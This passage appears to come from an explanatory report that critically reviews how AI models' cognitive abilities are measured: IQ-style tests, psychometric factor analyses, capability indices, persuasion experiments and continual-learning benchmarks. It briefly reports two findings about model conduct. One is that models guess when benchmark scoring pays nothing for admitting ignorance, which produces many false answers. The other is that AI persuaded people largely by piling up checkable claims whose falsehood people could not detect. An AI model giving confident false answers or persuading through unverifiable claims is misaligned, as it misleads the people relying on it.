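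This alternative penalizes zeros heavily. If any ability scores zero, M(p) is zero for the whole lower half of the range, so the total can't exceed 50% even if the other nine abilities are perfect. The arithmetic mean would be 90%. *A Definition of AGI* uses this case, a system with 90% overall and no memory storage, to warn that its own total could mislead, and recommends reporting the whole profile.

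Totals that penalize zeros have a further problem, because whether a score is zero can depend on how abilities are divided. If memory storage and memory retrieval were a single ability, as they are in the "memory" faculty of Burnell and colleagues, GPT-5 would score 4 points out of 20 on it, or 20%. The geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would then be 54% instead of zero, even though GPT-5 had not changed. The arithmetic mean also depends on how abilities are divided, but much less, and would rise from 57% to 61%.

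The right total depends on what it is used for. The arithmetic mean is reasonable for following progress from one model to the next, and its 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 reflects gains on seven of the ten abilities. The zero matters more than any average when deciding whether a system could do a job that needs memory from one week to the next.

The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a system that proved theorems no mathematician has proved would get the same 10. The cap suits a test of whether a system is at human level, because it stops a model from making up for poor memory with superhuman mathematics. But the score can't show how far above people a system is, and two models with 57% could differ enormously in what they can do.

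### Models take the Wechsler test

*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to give language models a standard IQ test, the WAIS-IV, though it is already mainly of historical interest. The researchers turned test items into written prompts for ten models and gave the picture items to the six that could process images. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers, and the team converted the scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

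Most models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and the 99.5th in working memory. In perceptual reasoning, five of the six image models scored below the 1st percentile. The exception, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th. All six did extremely badly at Picture Completion, which shows a scene with something missing, such as a woman without a shadow beside a sign that casts one.

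Each of the six AI models scored at least 64 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning. Only about one person in 500 in the sample used to set the test's norms had a gap that large. A full-scale IQ would have given very little information about such a profile, and the researchers could not calculate one because they had left out the processing speed subtests.

A follow-up by Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, introduced new tests with a much higher ceiling. The WAIS-IV asks people to repeat lists of up to nine digits. The new version uses lists of up to 1,600 items, but the model only has to pick the matching list from four options. Another test uses balanced scales. If three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, for example, the model has to say what balances one yellow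 triangle. This test has one version in words and one in pictures, both built on the same equations. Six Google models took all the tests, and the table shows three of them, from the oldest to the newest.

| Percentage correct | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced scales, in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balanced scales, in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
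| Finding what is missing in a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The authors conclude that the models' visual organization remained "largely stagnant" and suggest a basic limit in how developers build them. Their own results only weakly support this. Scores for finding the missing detail stayed near 54% over the first three models, but then rose to 63%, 69% and 80%. On the balanced scales, the gap between words and pictures disappeared. Each test has only 39 to 49 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement is clear.

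The new tests have no human norms, so these results don't show whether Gemini does better or worse than people. A score of 80% on the missing details could be excellent or poor by human standards. The team used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference point instead.

### NeuroCognition

The NeuroCognition benchmark includes human results, though from very few people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular abilities and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

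The first is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of nine patterns with the last one missing. The test-taker works out what changes across the rows and columns and chooses the missing pattern from eight options. The researchers used an existing set of picture puzzles and made a text version with strings of letters, digits and symbols in the grid.

The second test measures spatial working memory. A counter is hidden in one of eight boxes, and the player opens one box at a time to find it. The counter then moves to a box it has not been in before, and the player searches again, until every box has held it. The harder version has 12 boxes and two counters. The score is the share of counters found, multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors, such as reopening a box the player has just seen empty. A player who finds every counter but makes 4 such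 errors in 40 guesses scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player matches cards by color, shape or number without being told which of the three is the current rule. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and after five correct answers in a row the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so someone who needs ten guesses gets 0.5.

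Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took the text version of the matrices. With multiple choice, people got 43% of the text matrices right, GPT-5 got 54%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast got 69%. An earlier study had found that people get about 81% right on the picture version, and the models generally did worse on pictures than on text. The best models matched or beat the human range on the text versions of all three tests. Overall, the models came closest to people on card sorting, where several also reached the human range with pictures.

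The box test gave the most informative comparison because the researchers tested people both with and without a record of their previous moves. A language model has no memory from one turn to the next, so the software has to show it this record each time. People averaged 0.900 without the record and 0.981 with it, and all of them blamed their earlier errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even though they always had the record.

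Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble keeping information in mind, while models have trouble working with information they already have. The conclusion about people is well supported, but the one about models is less certain. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 on one version of the test when it received the picture's information in words as well. Without the words, it may have had trouble reasoning about what it saw, as the researchers believe, or it may have misread the picture. Most of the best models' errors were in tracking, such as reopening empty boxes, but a model that misread the grid would make those errors too.

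The models were also much less consistent than people. Over three identical runs of the easy picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so it must have done well on some attempts and badly on others. The researchers then ranked the versions of the box and card tests by score, separately for each person and model. People largely found the same versions hard, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people's rankings. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's rankings about as well as people's matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative, so it is risky to predict which versions such a model will do well on from which ones people find easy.

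The human participants were mostly in their twenties, and several had a lot of experience with such tests, so they don't represent adults in general well. The researchers also limited how much the models could write and reason on each turn, which may have hurt some models' performance.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists establish it by checking, for example, whether people who do well on a memory test also do well on other tasks that need memory. This evidence comes from people, so it does not necessarily apply to a machine that may reach its answers differently.

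A vocabulary test can reveal something about a person's wider abilities because few people often come across words like "investiture", and those who can define them have usually read widely and remembered what they read. But even rare words appear many times in a language model's training text. On the 184-word vocabulary test in the 2026 Google study, the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones, and even the oldest model got 96% right, so the test no longer separates models that learn well from those that don't.

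The same study suggests that a model's score can depend on the format of the test. Gemini 1.5 Flash got that 96% by choosing among five definitions, but it reached only the 9th percentile on the WAIS-IV vocabulary subtest, where it had to write its own definitions for psychologists to mark. The two tests also used different words, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they give very different impressions of the model's vocabulary.

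An IQ score is meaningless if the test-taker has already seen the answers, and a model may have seen them in its training text. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones, because a model that has memorized an answer may fail when the wording changes. The new Wechsler-style tests and the text matrices in NeuroCognition use newly generated items. This addresses memorized answers, but a developer could still train a model on a million generated matrices, and Chollet points out that enough practice can produce skill without intelligence.

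Turning a spoken or visual test into text can change what it measures. In the Wechsler test, a person hears the digits once and must remember them, but a model has the list in its prompt and can refer back to it while answering. The model's task is therefore closer to copying than to remembering. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave models an advantage in this way. In the box test, a written record removed about four-fifths of the shortfall in people's scores, which gives an idea of how much this can matter. Conversion can also put models at a disadvantage. When told to listen, some models replied that they were listening, or that they could not hear, instead of repeating the digits.

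A test can also hide differences when its maximum score is too low. All ten models in the 2024 study repeated nine digits, the longest list in the test, and so did about one in six people aged 25 to 29. The test could not distinguish those people from a system that can repeat hundreds of digits.

Human norms also come from people with bodies. In one WAIS-IV subtest, people arrange blocks by hand, and in another they are timed as they copy symbols with a pencil. The 2024 study had to drop both. Even where a timed comparison is possible, a model's speed depends partly on the computers it runs on, so it could change from one day to the next. A model also has no age, so the researchers had to choose an age group to compare it with. They chose people in their late twenties, but the norms for 70-year-olds would have given different percentiles for the same answers.

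*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) draws the most sweeping conclusion from such problems, that applying CHC theory to language models is a "category error" and comparing them with human intelligence is meaningless. Its evidence does not support this. The paper reports that models scored close to zero on knowledge questions under exact matching, and also that they scored 100%, which can't both be true. In its main example, a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" gets no credit because the expected answer is "Paris". This is a flaw in the marking rule, since a human examiner would accept the answer.

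A better way to find out whether a test works on models is to validate it on them, as psychologists did on people. Haznitrama and colleagues began doing this by comparing each of their tests with another benchmark that seems to require the same ability. Scores on the picture matrices correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's original visual puzzles, but only six models had results on both. For the box and card tests, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.24 across ten models, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models. So there is some evidence that the matrices measure visual reasoning in models too, but little evidence yet that the other two tests measure the same abilities in models as in people.

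### Google DeepMind's proposal

Burnell and colleagues designed their 2026 framework with several of these problems in mind. They argue that earlier attempts, including the AGI score, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Unlike the ten CHC-based abilities, their ten faculties include separate scores for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows and doesn't know), but none for mathematics. They would measure speed alongside the faculties, not as one of them.

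Evaluators would first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks would stay private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results. The tasks would also vary in format, so that a system's score would not depend only on how well it handled one format, such as multiple choice or pictures. The representative sample of adults described earlier would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators would calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outscored on each faculty. If it outscored 700 of 1,000 people on attention and 150 on learning, its profile would show the 70th percentile for attention and the 15th for learning.

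These percentiles would make a claim about every ability much easier to check than the AGI score does, because each refers to the same sample of people. They would still need error margins. The authors list the main sources of uncertainty as poorly designed tasks, weak construct validity and variation between repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scattered results on the box test show how large that variation can be. In their strictest profile, a system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They say such a system would match almost anyone in the sample on every one, but that the result would need further checks.

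The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Much of the framework lacked good tests when it appeared, so in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues also announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new ones. The contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). Entries were open until April 16, with results due on June 1. Entrants could try their tests on leading models right away. To turn the results into percentiles, somebody would also have to give the winning tests to the sample of adults.

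## Statistical studies of whether AI has one general ability

An ability profile describes each of a system's abilities separately. Psychologists also speak of general intelligence in people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since found a stronger form of this pattern in the scores of AI models, but the statistics support a much weaker conclusion than that AI has general intelligence too.

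### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between two mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. When tests correlate like this, a single dimension, called the general factor or g, accounts for much of the variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts its usual share at 40 to 60%.

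An invented example with four tests shows where such a percentage comes from. The table gives the correlation between each pair of tests.

| | Vocabulary | Grammar | Rotating shapes | Jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grammar | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Jigsaws | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

A common method is principal component analysis. It first converts all scores to z-scores, so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and the four variances add up to 4. It then finds the weighted sum of the four z-scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could increase the sum's variance without limit.

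Every row of this table adds up to 2.4, so the four tests get equal weights of ½. The variance of the weighted sum is found by multiplying each of the 16 entries by the weights of its row and column and adding the results, which gives ¼ × 9.6 = 2.4. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.4 of the total variance of 4, or 60%. If the four tests were uncorrelated, no weighted sum could account for more than 25%.

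The method then repeats the search among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first. In this example, the result is the two verbal scores minus the two spatial scores. It accounts for another 20% of the variance and separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes.

The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance with five tests but 52.5% with twenty. Using fewer tests therefore makes the general factor look stronger.

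A strong factor doesn't prove that people have a single capacity that causes it. Krakauer distinguishes the two and lists theories that accept the factor without assuming a single capacity. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations would arise if each test used some of the mind's many small processes and different tests shared some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when reading expands a child's vocabulary.

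A general factor also does not imply a high level of ability, because researchers have found one in dogs and mice. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to define "artificial general intelligence" as positive correlations between abilities, whatever their level. A rather weak set of systems could then have AGI. This use of the term is coherent, but someone who uses it this way is not making any of the four claims that people usually have in mind when they call an AI as intelligent as a human.

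### The same analysis on AI models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. They chose 12 tests and assigned each to a broad ability from CHC theory, such as reasoning or specialized knowledge. For example, they counted HellaSwag as a reasoning test. In HellaSwag, a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible continuation.

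Models that scored higher on one of the 12 tests tended to score higher on the others. The analysis found a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance according to Krakauer, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but the gains shrank as size increased.

Ilić and Gignac use the neutral term "artificial general ability" and do not claim to have found general intelligence. They leave open whether the models mainly show achievement, meaning what they have acquired in training. Krakauer reads them as favoring achievement. Their tests could hardly settle the question, since a model can score well through intelligence or achievement. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that benchmark developers seldom define what they are measuring as carefully as psychologists do, so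 a benchmark labeled a reasoning test may largely measure something else.

Krakauer's own study tracks the factor over time, using 39 well-known models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores are missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

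Krakauer then dropped the science benchmark and analyzed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor was strongest when every company took the same approach of using larger models and more data, and it weakened as companies began to specialize. The last period covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

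The 64% figure provides almost no evidence because it is based on only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the period has too few models for a significance test. When the analysis adds models one by one in order of release, without dropping earlier ones, the first component stays above 90% to the end.

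There is better evidence for a smaller decline. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models. That may be right, but average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and benchmarks separate models less well as scores approach the maximum. When the models in a sample differ less in overall ability, chance and small quirks account for more of the remaining differences, so the correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before.

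Krakauer also infers that models trade off some abilities against others, because the benchmarks correlate negatively (−0.24 on average) after the first component is subtracted. But the subtraction itself produces this result. If a model's five scores are expressed relative to its own average, they add up to zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks of about equal weight, this alone gives an average correlation of around −0.25. The positive correlations that remain, between competition mathematics and science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

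### From a strong factor to general intelligence

Benchmark scores are correlated partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both grow with age. To adjust for this, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and analyzed only how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so improvement over time is far from a full explanation.

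Unlike people in a good psychological sample, the models in these studies are also not independent of one another. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks. On Hugging Face, many models are modified versions of a few originals, and a filter based on names can't remove that shared ancestry. Because so many of the 591 models are related, the 66% is less certain than the sample size suggests.

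Model size may matter even more. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects a model's size, meaning the number of its adjustable values. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for size, so any effect of size on all scores at once looks like a general ability. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects several separate abilities, which, together with measurement error, produce the benchmark scores. This statistical model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training.

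This doesn't rule out a general ability, since a larger model might do better on everything because it has more of that ability. But size could produce the same correlations without any shared ability. For example, a company might sell a spell-checker, a route planner and a chess program as a bundle in cheap, standard and premium versions, with better versions of all three programs in the more expensive bundles. Scores on spelling, routes and chess would be highly correlated across the bundles, and one factor would account for nearly all the variance, even though the programs had nothing in common except the price. Language models surely share more between tasks than these programs do, but showing that requires evidence other than the correlations.

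Even if AI models do have one general ability, the correlations don't show how high it is. If every model had scored 20 points lower on every benchmark, the correlations and the factor would be the same. Krakauer scores each model on a scale from 0, for the weakest of the 19 (Llama 2 70B Chat), to 100, for the strongest (OpenAI's o1-preview). GPT-4 scores 58, a little over halfway between those two models, but the scale doesn't show whether an average adult would score 10 or 300.

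Factor analysis also misses any ability that all models lack. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who have developed an alternative method, points out that factor analysis can only detect abilities on which the models in the sample differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample scored zero, a memory test would add nothing to the analysis, and the general factor would look just as strong. Results can also change with the sample. As the ADeLe Team notes, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in 2023, Ilić found one the same year, and Greg Burnham of the research organization Epoch AI found two in 2025.

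The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, but these beliefs are compatible. Suppose every model is far above people in mathematics and far below them in reading diagrams, and the better models are better at both. The scores would then yield one strong factor across the models, even though each model's abilities would be very jagged by human standards.

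### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single number can still be useful for comparing models with one another. Benchmarks go out of use once the best models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in late 2025, deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing. As Federiakin explains, a plain average treats all questions as equally hard, whereas this method gives more credit for harder ones. It assumes that success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the scores. In its simplest form:

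Success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark. Model B scores 97% on the same benchmark and 30% on a hard one, and model C scores 60% on the hard one but was never tested on the easy one. Setting the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 gives A an ability of 2.2 and B an ability of 3.5. B's score of 30% then implies that the hard benchmark's difficulty is about 4.3, and C's score of 60% implies that C's ability is about 4.7. C therefore ranks well above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

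The zero point in this calculation is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would change none of the predictions, so neither an ability of 4.7 nor a score on the index shows how a model compares with people. Researchers could place people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks, but a single number would describe people badly if their strengths differed from the models'. For example, no single ability value would predict both results for someone who reads cluttered diagrams easily but fails PhD-level science questions.

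The ADeLe Team also objects that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, and that one dimension explains and predicts less than several. But the team has a rival method to promote, and Krakauer's 90% figure suggests that one number captures most of the differences between models on the usual benchmarks. The index seems a reasonable tool for following progress from one model to the next.

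### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

The rival method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), starts from the tasks instead of comparing models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question can demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three sample questions for every level.

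OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five members of the research team rated 50 questions per scale and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is a fairly lenient test, because people outside the team might have read the descriptions differently.

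The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, using only the questions that are at least as demanding on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science questions right, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. If the researchers repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its measured ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change it either.

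The result is an ability profile for each model. Among the 15 language models tested, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models were clearly better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds. None of the 15 models is newer than January 2025, so the profiles are out of date.

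A profile can also help predict failures. A model at level 4 in logic and level 2 in chemistry will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in both. Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They tested the program on pairs of questions, one that the model had answered correctly and one that it had not. On benchmarks the program had never seen, it gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success in 75% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 69%. This is good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for models.

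The link between the scales and human ability is weaker. Zhou and colleagues intend each level to be about ten times as selective as the one below, so that nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, about one person in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule on the knowledge scales, matching levels to stages of education from elementary school to graduate school and looking at how many people complete each stage and how specialized they become. They then applied it to all the other scales as a rule of thumb. The rule is at least plausible for chemistry, but attention and understanding other minds have no corresponding stages of education from which to estimate how many people reach each level.

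Read literally, Llama's 4.3 means that it answers about half of the science questions that only one person in 2,000 could answer. That would not make it equal to the best person in 2,000, since the person who can answer a question about enzymes probably can't answer one about neutron stars. The levels also don't specify which population the 2,000 people come from. Giving the rated questions to a representative sample of adults would show whether the rule holds, but only for the lower levels, because a sample of 1,000 people would probably include no one who could answer a level 5 question.

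## Experiments on what language models know, say, learn and remember

Many AI researchers believe that language models know more than any person and can write fluently about nearly all of it, yet lack some abilities that ordinary people have. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) say in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that models have far broader factual knowledge than any individual, but that their ability to perceive and act in visually complex surroundings is still fragile. *Cognitive Dark Matter* lists lifelong learning, mental flexibility and awareness of one's own performance among the missing abilities.

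According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle that will last for years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026.

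### What models know and what they invent

The claim about knowledge is mostly right. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues collected difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right, and skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access. On a selected subset of the questions, PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70%, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Each expert answered questions only in their own field, while the model answered all of them, so its lead over any one person across all three subjects is larger than the gap between these scores.

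But a model that knows a lot may also give many false answers. In 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for the models of 2024. Without web access, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false ones.

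*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) partly blames the way benchmarks are scored. A right answer usually earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. Under this scoring, o4-mini does slightly better than its successor. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and its successor −4. The results show that the number of correct answers alone is a poor guide to how far to trust a model. They don't show that people know more than models, because few people could answer many of these questions from memory.

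### AI against debate champions and canvassers

It is harder to measure how articulate a model is, but researchers can measure how well it persuades. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

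The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
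| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (several models) | – | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

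The AI's one large advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making false claims.

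In the fourth experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is strong evidence that AI is better than expert humans at one task, persuading people in short text conversations. It is weaker evidence that AI is more eloquent, because the AI only matched the best debaters sentence for sentence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and nobody spoke aloud, so a debater in front of an audience or a canvasser at the door might do better against AI.

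### Language and thought

Fluent language is usually a fair sign of intelligence in people, but *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is a poor sign in models. The paper distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "The keys are in the drawer, so the drawer is in the keys" is grammatically perfect but gets the situation wrong.

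Mahowald and colleagues based their distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the brain. Some people with severe damage to their language areas can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic or play chess. They judged models to be impressive at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence, which they thought often needed special training or separate software.

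The distinction still seems useful, although the verdict is partly out of date. Models that do well in mathematics contests clearly have more than grammar. But the persuasion study can't show how much more, because false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. To find out whether a model can think, researchers have to test its thinking directly.

### Learning on the job

Developers keep a model's numbers fixed after training partly because of a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, a neural network stores its knowledge across the same set of numbers, so adjusting them to learn something new overwrites some of what it had already learned. People forget too, but more gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories separately, while the rest of the cortex changes slowly.

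A model can still improve with experience if other software keeps a record and feeds it back to the model. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps by giving AI systems sequences of related problems. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

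Each system did the problems once with its earlier experience and once without. The difference shows how much it learned, whereas a high score alone might only show that it was good to begin with. The researchers then divided this difference by the largest improvement possible:

Gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it has a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input, had an average gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. The most expensive system, which maintained an elaborate "playbook" of lessons, gained only 8.6%. Systems often kept early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

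So the systems learned, but achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. We can't say how that compares with people, because the paper reports no human results. A perfect score may be impossible for anyone on some tasks, and people don't always improve with practice either. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people worked on up to 75 ARC-type visual puzzles for two hours. They became faster but slightly less accurate. But each puzzle has its own rule, so there was much less to learn and reuse than there is in a database.

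*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer assignments from 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. A system that learned nothing along the way but passed 75% of the levels it reached would get similar results, passing about 46% of all levels and finishing 24% of the tasks. The totals are therefore compatible with quite good work at every level, and unlike the gain measure, they can't separate learning from skill.

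*EdgeBench* (2026) gives clearer evidence that experience helps. On each of 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours without losing its progress or for six separate two-hour sessions, of which only the best result counted. It averaged 43.0 in the long sessions and 36.1 in the best short ones. Luck can't explain the difference, since the short sessions gave it more fresh attempts.

### A child's words and a model's

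Children learn language from far less text than models do. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), who organized the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on little text, estimate that a child needs fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At roughly three-quarters of a word each, that is about 11 trillion words:

11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

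A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years would need about 1.4 million years to hear as many as the model read.

This comparison makes the model look worse than it should, because the model also learned programming, law and dozens of languages. A fairer comparison is how much text each needs to reach the same level. In the BabyLM Challenge, the winning models trained on no more than 100 million words but scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions. Those tests covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks, so a child-sized amount of text may be enough for much of formal competence. It has not been enough for either a model or a 13-year-old to learn to write a legal brief.

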